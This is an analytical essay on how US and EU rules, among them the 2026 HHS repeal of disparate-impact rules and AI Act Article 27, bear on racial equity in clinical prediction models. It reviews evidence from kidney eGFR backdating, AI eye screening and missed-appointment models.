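Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal money. HHS's predecessor issued regulations under it in December 1964, and according to a later rule in the Federal Register, these already covered the "effect of" a practice. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private individuals could not sue over disparate impact under Title VI, which left patients dependent on the government to bring such cases.

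On 23 July 2026 HHS announced a final rule that removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations. It was following an executive order from President Trump, as the Departments of Justice (2025) and Commerce (2026) had already done. According to LeadingAge, an association of aged-care providers, HHS did not invite public comment first, and the change took effect immediately. HHS said it would have begun the change even without the order.

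HHS argues that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination, and that the old regulations therefore went further than the law. It also argues that those regulations encouraged hospitals and universities to make decisions based on race to avoid trouble with regulators. LeadingAge reports that HHS also cited constitutional concerns, confusion and the cost of compliance.

The practical argument has some force for clinical models. A hospital worried about unequal flagging rates could lower the threshold for one group until the rates matched, and so give some patients treatment that does more harm than good. But the legal test did not require equal rates, and a hospital could defend its threshold on medical grounds. HHS could have published guidance confirming that a calibrated score with a justified threshold was acceptable.

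NHeLP, an American health law organisation, was among the critics when the Justice Department made the same change. It argued that disparate impact rules had let communities challenge reduced access to care, harmful delays and disproportionate costs without proving explicit intent. This seems right for algorithms, because a hospital can do a lot of harm through a choice that nobody thought about. However, the *Sandoval* decision had already weakened the protection, because communities could complain to the government but could not sue.

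### What remains of a duty to examine effects by race

LeadingAge points out that the July change applies only to Title VI, but the change has probably also narrowed the protection against racial discrimination under Section 1557, at least as OCR will apply it. The 2024 rule under Section 1557 requires hospitals to comply with the specific prohibitions in the department's Title VI regulations, which no longer include a ban on discriminatory effects. A court might still read Section 1557 more broadly.

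A hospital must still look for tools that use race and must reduce the risk of discrimination from them. It also must not discriminate intentionally. HHS does not appear to require hospitals to compare how a model that does not use race affects different racial groups. The 2024 rule never explicitly required this comparison either, but hospitals had a reason to make it because they could face a disparate impact case.

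Their incentives are now mixed. HHS will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it investigates whether discrimination was intentional, so a cautious lawyer might advise a hospital not to collect figures that could count against it. But the law firm Pillsbury notes that the attorney general's July 2025 guidance recommended that organisations receiving federal funds evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria. Pillsbury sees a tension between that advice and the repeal.

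The 2024 and 2026 policies make hospitals wary of using race in a model, which can worsen calibration. In the UK Biobank study of diabetes prevention, Asian participants lost more than half of their potential gain when the model left out ethnicity. An American hospital could remove race from a similar model without ever checking the result and face little risk of action by OCR, even though its Asian patients would be worse off.

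### The European rights assessment

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Article 27 requires some deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use certain high-risk systems. It applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services, so it can cover both public and private hospitals. It also applies to any company that uses AI to assess risk and set prices for life or health insurance. The assessment must describe:

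- how the organisation will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- which people and groups the system is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to them;
- how staff will oversee the system;
- what the organisation will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

The organisation must send the results to the national authority that supervises AI products, and update the assessment when any of this information changes. If it has already covered some of these points in a data protection impact assessment, which EU privacy law requires for large-scale use of health data, the new assessment only has to complement the old one.

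Article 27 of the AI Act will not apply to many clinical models because it covers only the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. These include deciding who is eligible for essential public services, such as healthcare, and sorting emergency patients by urgency. Article 27 does not cover AI systems that are high-risk only because they are regulated products, such as medical devices that need approval from an independent body.

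A model that estimates cancer risk to guide treatment will usually be a medical device but not a listed use, so a hospital can adopt it without a rights assessment. An emergency triage system may be both, and the hospital would then need an assessment. Borderline cases may become clearer once the European Commission completes its guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, which were still in draft in July 2026, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

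The models that most directly guide treatment are among the least likely to need an assessment, which seems the wrong way round. Device law requires manufacturers to show that their products are safe and perform as intended, but a manufacturer can't know how many nurses a particular hospital has or which of its patients will not answer the phone.

The EU has also postponed the rules through the AI Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act that came into force on 27 July 2026, a few days before most of the high-risk obligations were due to start. The table combines dates from White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

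| Systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including the rights assessment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | August 2030 | August 2030 |

No European hospital has to complete a rights assessment under Article 27 yet. A public hospital that already uses a listed system when the obligations start will generally have until August 2030 to complete one, unless the system's design changes significantly. A private hospital with an unchanged older system may never have to complete one.

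According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus extends the legal basis under EU privacy law for certain processing of personal data to detect bias. This could make assessments more useful, because many European hospitals do not record patients' ethnicity and can't measure a gap between ethnic groups without it.

### A readmission score under both sets of rules

Suppose an American hospital buys a model that predicts which patients will need to return within 30 days of going home. It uses age, sex, diagnoses and past admissions, but not race, and is well calibrated for every racial group. Nurses phone all patients with a risk of 20% or more to check their medicines and book appointments. They reach 160 of 200 flagged White patients but only 100 of 200 flagged Black patients, mainly because more of the Black patients work shifts when they can't answer the phone.

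The hospital uses the score to help decide who receives care, so the score probably counts as a patient care decision support tool. Because the score uses age and sex, the hospital has to put it on its list and make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination. The hospital could justify both inputs by showing that they improve predictions. Calibration would help with this, but would not show that the nurses reach fewer Black patients.

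Until July 2026, OCR could have investigated the phone calls for disparate impact. The hospital would have had to explain why nurses called only during the day, and evening calls would have been a strong candidate for a less harmful alternative. OCR would now need evidence that the hospital intended to disadvantage Black patients. The difference of 60 patients could be part of that evidence, but it has an innocent explanation.

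The answer would change if the nurses were missing patients for another reason. If they called only in English, the hospital could be violating the 2024 rule's separate requirement to provide language assistance. If they could not reach deaf patients by phone, the hospital would have to offer another way to communicate. Neither duty depends on an intention to discriminate.

The 2024 rule still allows the hospital to take "nondiscriminatory steps" to overcome conditions that limit a group's participation. Offering evening calls or text messages to every flagged patient should qualify. Reserving evening calls for Black patients would be much riskier, because HHS has removed a provision that let organisations give special consideration to race when a group was poorly served.

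In the EU, a public hospital using the same score would first have to find out whether the score is a medical device. It probably is if the manufacturer sells it to guide the care of individual patients, and Article 27 would then apply only if the use was also on the Annex III list. Deciding who is eligible for the programme might be a use on that list, though it is unclear whether follow-up calls are an essential service.

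If Article 27 did apply, the hospital would have to identify shift workers or an ethnic minority as people the programme might fail to reach, and plan what to do about it. It would have to consider the phone calls as well as the score before the programme began. Article 27 doesn't limit the gap between groups or require the hospital to close it.

Even without an assessment, the hospital would have another reason to act, because the EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 covers healthcare and bans indirect discrimination, which is close to disparate impact. A neutral practice that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Patients in the EU can therefore challenge the daytime calls on grounds that American patients can no longer use under Title VI, if someone has data showing the disadvantage.

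### Evidence that legal duties changed practice

The clearest example of change comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, before the 2024 rule. American states had guidelines for rationing care if hospitals ran out of resources such as ventilators, and some could screen out disabled people without individually assessing their health. OCR investigated complaints and helped states rewrite the guidelines. According to the 2024 rule's explanation, six states revised theirs as a result.

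This shows that a regulator can get a decision rule changed when it has a specific complaint and the power to act on it. AI cases may turn out differently, because complainants could read the states' guidelines, whereas patients rarely know which model scored them. The revisions also don't show whether hospitals treated disabled patients differently afterwards.

There is no comparable evidence yet on the duties that began in May 2025, and it is too early for Article 27 to have changed anything. OCR could learn a lot with little effort by asking a sample of hospitals to list the tools they have identified and what they did about each one.

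## Measured effects on health disparities after deployment

Determining whether a model has left patients better off requires comparing their health, group by group, with and without the model. Even a complete list of hospitals' tools and precautions would not show this. Hospitals and regulators tend to monitor whether predictions stay accurate once staff start to act on them, which is easier. This can mislead them, because a model that changes treatment also changes the outcomes it predicts.

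### Accurate predictions that harm patients

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) imagine a cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients near the end of life. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour grows, and the model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. But in this example only fast-growing tumours respond to radiotherapy, so the centre ends up treating only patients who cannot benefit.

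The invented figures below show how this affects the model's apparent performance.

| | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Alive at six months if everyone has radiotherapy | 60 | 40 |
| Alive at six months if the centre follows the model | 60 | 20 |

Under the new policy, 20 more patients die within six months. Yet the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because withdrawing radiotherapy has widened the difference in survival that the model uses to rank patients. A centre that monitored only the AUROC would conclude that the model was a success.

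A model can worsen health disparities by learning the results of poor care. If hospitals have treated one group badly, an accurate model will predict worse outcomes for its members than for similar patients in other groups. Doctors who reserve a scarce treatment for patients with good prospects will then give that group even less of it, and the group's poor results will seem to confirm the prediction.

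In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models of this kind without assuming extreme treatment effects. Their proofs cover a simple case in which a hospital previously treated everyone or no one and the model adds a single yes-or-no characteristic. The proofs establish that the problem can arise, but not how often.

Monitoring accuracy can also lead a hospital to withdraw a useful model. If the hospital starts treating high-risk patients who previously went untreated, and the treatment works, their risk moves closer to everyone else's and the model's AUROC falls. The researchers suggest that this could help explain poor results such as those for Epic's sepsis model at Michigan. It probably explains little in that case, since doctors usually respond to a sepsis alert by treating the infection, which does not remove the diagnosis from the record.

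### What unchanged calibration implies

A calibration check would have flagged the cancer centre's model, because it predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 20% did. But the usual response to poor calibration is to update the model. The updated model would correctly predict 20% survival, and those patients would still not get the treatment they needed.

A more surprising result concerns models that stay calibrated. For any type of patient, the effect of introducing a model is

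Change in observed risk = change in the proportion treated × effect of treatment on risk

If the model was calibrated before launch and still is afterwards, the observed risk has not changed for any type of patient. So for each type, either staff treat these patients as they did before, or they have changed a treatment that makes no difference to the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model with unchanged calibration is not useful for treatment decisions.

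A model that stays well calibrated after deployment may still have helped patients. It could have spared them the side effects of a treatment that was doing nothing for them, or its benefit could be hidden because patients were getting sicker for other reasons. But a hospital that finds its model as well calibrated after a year as at launch should ask whether anybody has acted on its predictions.

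Comparing calibration between groups after launch can be misleading too. In the earlier example of uptake, both groups had an average predicted risk of 20%, but twice as many people accepted treatment in group A as in group B. The observed rates would be 16% in group A and 18% in group B, so the model would seem better calibrated for group B, which got half the benefit. If the hospital then recalibrated the model for each group, it would lower group A's scores more. Some people in group A could fall below the threshold and lose their treatment because it had reduced their group's observed rate.

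Hospitals can avoid this problem by checking calibration before staff see the scores, as Stanford does in its silent runs. After that, they need to monitor patients' treatment and health as well as the model's accuracy. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, regulators' plans for monitoring AI in the United States and Europe have focused on predictive performance.

### Designs that can show an effect

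The most convincing design is a cluster randomised trial, in which researchers randomly assign some clinicians or clinics to use the model and compare their patients with those of the others. Randomising individual patients is simpler, but a doctor who has learned from the model's scores may start to treat patients in the comparison group differently. To study a disparity between two demographic groups, researchers estimate the model's effect in each and subtract one estimate from the other.

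A health system that intends to give every clinic the model can still learn a lot by staggering the launch across clinics in random order. Each month, researchers can compare the clinics that have the model with those still waiting for it. This takes more planning than a single launch date, and the analysis has to account for changes over time that affect all clinics.

Often the model is already in use everywhere, so researchers can only compare outcomes with those from before deployment. A simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the model's effect from that of anything else that changed in the meantime, such as a new drug or the end of a pandemic. Researchers can strengthen the comparison by measuring the outcome many times before deployment, projecting that trend forwards and looking for a sudden departure from it. They can also look at people or outcomes that the model should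 not have affected. If those improved as well, the model probably didn't cause the improvement.

### The sample needed to compare groups

Detecting a difference in effect between two groups takes about four times as many patients as detecting an overall effect of the same size. Suppose half of the *N* patients in a trial are treated with the help of the model, and the outcome has variance σ². The average outcome in each half then has variance 2σ²/*N*, and the estimated effect, which is the difference between the two averages, has variance 4σ²/*N*.

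If a trial has two equally large patient groups, each contains *N*/2 patients, and the estimated effect within each group has variance 8σ²/*N*. The difference between the two estimates has variance 16σ²/*N*, four times that of the overall effect. Because variance is inversely proportional to the number of patients, the researchers need 4*N* patients to estimate this difference as precisely as *N* patients estimate the overall effect.

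A trial needs more patients to detect a difference in effect between two groups than to detect an overall effect of the same size. If one group makes up a proportion *q* of the patients, the number needed is multiplied by 1/[*q*(1 − *q*)], which is 4 for equal groups and about 11 when *q* is 10%. For example, a trial needs about 1,800 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in risk from 20% to 15%. To detect a difference in effect of five percentage points between two groups, it needs about 7,200 patients if the groups are equal and 20,000 if one makes up a tenth of the total. Halving the difference would quadruple these numbers, and a cluster trial needs extra patients because people at the same clinic tend to have similar results.

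Researchers sometimes test for a benefit in each group separately. If the benefit is statistically significant in White patients but not in Asian patients, they may report that only White patients gained. Often, though, the study included too few Asian patients to detect a benefit of the same size.

### Two reviews of the evidence

At the request of Congress, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality commissioned *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health*, a December 2023 review of 58 studies. Only seven used an algorithm to manage patients or reported real patients' outcomes. The others simulated the results, usually by applying an algorithm to old records or synthetic data.

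Seventeen studies examined whether algorithms affect disparities. Five found that algorithms may reduce disparities, 11 that they perpetuate or worsen them, and one that they have no effect. Researchers have more reason to study an algorithm they already suspect, so these figures do not show that most clinical algorithms are harmful. Four of the studies concerned rules for rationing care in a crisis, which hospitals seldom have to use. None was a randomised trial, and the reviewers rated all 17 at moderate or high risk of bias.

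Whether an algorithm used race did not by itself determine its effect on disparities. Four of the algorithms in these studies used race, and three of those four reduced disparities or had the potential to. One was a revised kidney allocation system, whose designers had included race specifically to counteract an existing disparity.

Three of the 17 studies and 41 others tested ways to reduce bias. The reviewers sorted these methods into six categories, and some studies tested more than one.

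| Remedy | Studies |
|---|---|
| Removing an input, usually race or ethnicity | 24 |
| Adding an input | 9 |
| Replacing an input with a different measure | 5 |
| Using data from a more representative population | 4 |
| Changing the statistical method | 3 |
| Using separate algorithms or thresholds for different groups | 2 |

All six remedies the reviewers found alter the model, its data or its threshold. None involves better documentation or patient participation in design, although the reviewers also looked for remedies in how hospitals introduce and use algorithms. AHRQ still recommends more transparency and involvement of patients and communities. Those recommendations may well be right, but they are based on judgement rather than on studies of their effects.

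The reviewers later extended their search to September 2023 and published a journal version, *The Impact of Health Care Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities* (Siddique, Tipton and colleagues). It covered 63 studies, including 51 modelling studies and one randomised trial. Its main conclusion was again that algorithms can reduce, perpetuate or worsen disparities, whether or not they use race.

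Simulations are useful, especially for rejecting a bad idea before it reaches patients, but they assume that doctors will follow the score and that patients will accept what doctors offer. Even a careful forecast can be very wrong, as happened with the simulations behind the new lung allocation score, which predicted gains for patients with type O blood.

### Kidney function and lost waiting time

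The best national evidence concerns an equation much simpler than most AI. Doctors judge kidney function by the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), calculated from the level of a waste product in the blood. The widely used 1999 equation raised the result by 21% for Black patients, on the mistaken theory that they have more muscle (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026, *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*). Later versions used smaller adjustments.

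The 1999 race adjustment to eGFR, an estimate of kidney function, delayed transplants for Black patients. In the United States, patients generally start to accumulate waiting time for a donated kidney when their eGFR falls to 20 or when they begin dialysis. A Black patient whose eGFR was 17 without the adjustment had an eGFR of 20.6 with it, and so did not yet qualify by eGFR.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) banned race-based equations for transplant decisions on 27 July 2022. The ban helped patients who had yet to qualify but did not restore the waiting time others had already lost. So since 5 January 2023, OPTN has required every kidney transplant programme to search old records for Black candidates who would have qualified sooner without the race-based equations, and to request that their waiting time be backdated. Programmes had a year to review their existing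 lists and must still check each new candidate, according to *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025).

Khazanchi and colleagues studied the policy's effect on 181,314 transplant candidates, about 31% of whom were Black. HealthDay (2026) reports that 21,119 candidates had gained waiting time by June 2025, with a median gain of 1.7 years. The researchers projected earlier trends forwards to estimate the effect. When the policy began, the transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings. Among all other candidates it rose by 0.6, which was not statistically significant. Both rates then declined by the same small amount each month, so Black candidates kept their relative gain.

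Another result makes it more likely that the policy caused the increase. Waiting time counts in the queue for kidneys from deceased donors, but not when a relative or friend donates one. The medical news site ConsultantLive reports that transplants from deceased donors increased among Black candidates, while transplants from living donors did not change significantly. If Black patients' care had been improving for some other reason, both kinds of transplant might have increased.

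It is less certain that nobody else lost out. L. Ebony Boulware, who was not involved in the study, says in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) that the findings suggest the policy did not harm people of other races. But when some people move up a queue, others wait longer unless more kidneys become available. If every extra transplant had used a kidney that would otherwise have gone to one of the other candidates, their transplant rate would have fallen by only about 2.4 per 1,000 listings, because there are more than twice as many of them. A loss that small would be easy to miss, particularly as the total number of transplants was growing. Even if it occurred, there is a good case that those kidneys should have gone to people whom the old equation had held back.

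The increase came when transplant programmes began to backdate waiting time, more than five months after they had started using race-free results, so correcting the equation did not produce it alone. The corrected equation determined which patients had lost time, backdating moved them up the queue, and OPTN had the power to make every programme backdate. A hospital that corrects a biased model without looking for the patients the model has already failed may see much less benefit.

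### Patients without old records

The remedy helped only patients whose old blood tests the hospital could find. At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, Obayemi and colleagues studied 274 Black candidates who were potentially eligible. Of these, 109 gained waiting time, but 104 had no suitable test result on record. Another 26 had already had a transplant, 26 had left the list, and nine had died. The 109 got back an average of 2.7 years, and 27 of them had received a kidney by July 2024.

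At two other hospitals, 26% and 54% of candidates gained time. In Glasgow's *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting List* (2026), Jesse Schold of the University of Colorado says that 32% of Black candidates' listings nationwide were modified in the first year. Schold suspects that patients with better access to care had more old test results to show. If so, the policy could have widened gaps among Black patients even as it narrowed the gap between Black and other patients.

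The Chicago figures do not confirm this suspicion. Patients who gained time did not differ significantly from the others in insurance, education or neighbourhood deprivation, though the sample was small. It also left out people who had never reached the waiting list, who probably have the worst access to care.

OPTN has since tightened the rules. The updated requirements apply to all programmes from 10 September 2025, according to OPTN's *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025). Poff explains that each programme must write down where it will search for old results, and must tell every candidate whether it found any and whether it has asked for more waiting time. Candidates have a strong reason to act on this information, and one who learns that the hospital found nothing can ask a former doctor for the missing test.

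Transparency probably also helped earlier. The race adjustment was part of a published equation, so anyone who used it could see and question the adjustment. The task force that recommended removing the adjustment involved patients as well as experts. Neither fact proves that openness or participation caused the change, but critics would have found it much harder to challenge a proprietary model with the same flaw.

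### Drug doses and clinical trials

Doctors also use eGFR to decide which drugs are safe and how much to prescribe, so a lower result does not always help the patient. Suppose a drug's instructions rule it out below an eGFR of 30. A Black patient with an eGFR of 32 under an old equation may fall below 30 under the new one and lose the drug. This may prevent an overdose if the new figure is more accurate, but the patient loses a useful treatment if the old dose was doing no harm.

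AHRQ found studies suggesting that race-free results could lead to underdosing or wrongly exclude Black patients from drugs and clinical trials. These effects were mostly predictions, and further research is needed to determine whether they occur and how much harm they do.

The effect on doses also depends on which formula a pharmacist uses. Many still use Cockcroft-Gault, an older formula with no adjustment for race, so changing the eGFR equation would not affect their calculations. That may soon change, because in June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations called for a nationwide switch to race-free eGFR for decisions about medication. Hospitals that switch could compare doses, side effects and treatment failures by race before and after, since transplant rates don't show how well the equation works for those decisions.

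Marika Cusick, a researcher at Stanford, notes in the university's *Removing Race Adjustment in Chronic Kidney Disease Care* that a new equation does not necessarily change what doctors do, because eGFR is only one of the things that guide their decisions. A doctor may refer a patient to a kidney specialist because of a urine test or a family history, whichever equation the laboratory uses. OPTN's rule on waiting time left much less to a doctor's discretion.

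### Eye screening where patients already are

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, but treatment works well if doctors catch the damage early. American guidelines recommend a yearly eye test for adults with diabetes, but many miss it, and access has been especially limited for some groups, including Black patients (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Increases Access and Health Equity in Underserved Populations*). In 2018 the FDA cleared an AI system that can diagnose the damage in an ordinary clinic. A staff member photographs the patient's eyes, and the system gives a result without a specialist.

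The ACCESS trial randomly assigned young people with diabetes to an AI test for diabetic retinopathy or to usual care. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* reports that more of those offered the AI test got the screening they were due. Patients who were told during the visit that they had signs of disease were also more likely to see an eye specialist afterward. The paper concludes more tentatively that the tests "may mitigate" disparities affecting young people from ethnic minorities and poorer backgrounds. Some participants already knew the technology from an earlier study, so they may have been unusually willing to try it.

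Johns Hopkins Medicine, which has more than 30 primary care sites, began introducing an AI test for diabetic eye disease in 2020. Huang, Channa and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* that underserved patients benefited. The study is closer to everyday care than a trial, but its results are harder to interpret because the pandemic disrupted appointments during the same period and clinics that adopt a new test may differ from those that do not. Michael Abramoff, a co-author, founded the company whose system the FDA cleared in 2018.

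Much of the benefit probably comes from examining patients' eyes while they are already at the clinic, so they don't have to arrange, travel to or take time off work for a second appointment. Photographing the eyes in the same clinic and sending the pictures to a specialist would remove most of those obstacles too. AI adds an immediate result, which matters if patients are more likely to seek treatment when they hear the result in person. A trial comparing the two approaches would show how much of the effect depends on AI.

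Equal screening does not guarantee equal treatment. In the invented example below, 200 people in each group have eye disease. At first, the clinic refers everyone to a specialist for a test. It then introduces an AI test. 95% of patients take the AI test, and it detects 90% of cases.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with eye disease | 200 | 200 |
| Found and treated after an ordinary referral | 120 (60% attend) | 60 (30% attend) |
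| Found by the AI test | 171 | 171 |
| Treated after the AI test | 120 (70% attend) | 68 (40% attend) |

The gap in diagnosis falls from 60 people to zero, but the gap in treatment falls only from 60 to 52. To protect more people's sight, the clinic would have to help them reach the specialist. Studies that follow patients only through the test could therefore greatly overstate the effect on equity.

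The cost of equipment can also keep AI tests out of clinics that serve poorer patients. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a trial of an AI test for eye disease that works with a cheaper handheld camera. The system met its accuracy targets in 626 people, and the researchers found no racial, ethnic or sex bias. But about 108 of the participants were Black, and if 29% of them had eye disease, as in the whole sample, the detection rate for Black patients would be based on roughly 31 people. If the true rate were 90%, the estimate would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The trial shows that the cheaper test is usable, but it measured accuracy rather than access, so it does not show that clinics in poor areas will buy the test.

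### One missed-appointment score, two uses

Clinics can use a model that predicts missed appointments to double-book patients who are unlikely to attend, as in San Francisco, or to help those patients get there. Such models therefore offer an unusually clear test of whether the model or the clinic's response matters more.

Even with perfectly calibrated predictions, if a clinic books two patients into one slot and each has a 40% risk of missing it, both will turn up 36% of the time. Double-booking might also make the predictions come true, since a patient who has waited an hour because of it may be less keen to return, and each absence raises the patient's next score. If phone calls succeed, by contrast, patients who were predicted to miss their appointments attend, and the model appears to overestimate their risk.

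Flagel (2026) collects studies of both uses in *Prediction without intervention*. Three studies of double-booking gave very uncertain evidence of any effect. The table uses only randomised studies to compare some of the better-tested alternatives.

| What patients received | Who received it | Missed appointments in comparison group | Missed appointments with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder calls, American safety-net health system | Patients the model flagged | 36% | 33% |
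| The same calls, Black patients only | Patients the model flagged | 42% | 36% |
| Reminder calls, American primary care clinic | Patients the model flagged | 29.2% | 22.8% |
| One automated call or text, American health system | No selection by a model | 7.5% and 10.5% in two trials | 6.5% and 8.2% |
| Best of eight new text messages, 14 Israeli hospitals | No selection by a model | 21.1% with the standard message | 14.2% |

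The study by Tarabichi and colleagues is the most relevant to disparities. It took place in a safety-net system, which serves many people with low incomes or no insurance. The researchers checked the model's calibration separately in Black and White patients, then had schedulers phone people with a predicted risk of 15% or more. Nearly 6,000 patients took part. The study is a rare example of a team checking subgroup calibration, choosing a supportive response and then measuring the result by race.

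The result is encouraging but not conclusive, partly because fewer missed appointments are only a step towards better health. Showing that the calls helped Black patients more than others also requires comparing the effects on the two groups directly. If Black patients made up half the sample, the figures in the table would imply no improvement among the other patients and a difference in effect of six percentage points, with a margin of error of about five. That difference would barely be statistically significant, and a different mix of patients could change the answer.

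It is harder to say how much the model contributed. Flagel notes that no study has compared reminding only patients selected by a model with reminding everyone. Hospitals in Israel cut missed appointments by a third by rewording a text message, without predicting anything. The patients and settings differ too much to conclude that rewording works better than a model. But a clinic that can text everyone cheaply may have little need for a model, and texting everyone ensures that no patient is denied a message because of a low score.

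Prediction is more useful when staff can't help every patient. In *Behavioral and Engagement Predictors of Arthroplasty Clinic No-Shows*, a study of joint replacement clinics, Alananzeh, Khabaz and Liu (2026) found that the 20% of appointments with the highest predicted risk included about 60% of those that patients missed. If staff had time to phone only a fifth of patients, using the model to choose them would reach about three times as many likely absences as choosing at random. A call might not be enough to get those patients to the clinic. In one trial that offered patients a navigator, a staff member who helps people get to their care, the risk of a missed appointment fell by 45%.

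Calling only patients above a risk threshold can save staff time but leave some groups with less help. *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show* tested a model that predicts missed appointments in primary care. The model was modestly useful when staff contacted patients above a risk of 20% to 30%, but it overestimated risk for high-risk patients and underestimated it for low-risk ones. The researchers warn that, depending on the threshold, patients from some racial and ethnic groups could miss out on a call. A clinic could measure this by also phoning a random sample of patients below the threshold and comparing how much the calls improve attendance in each group.
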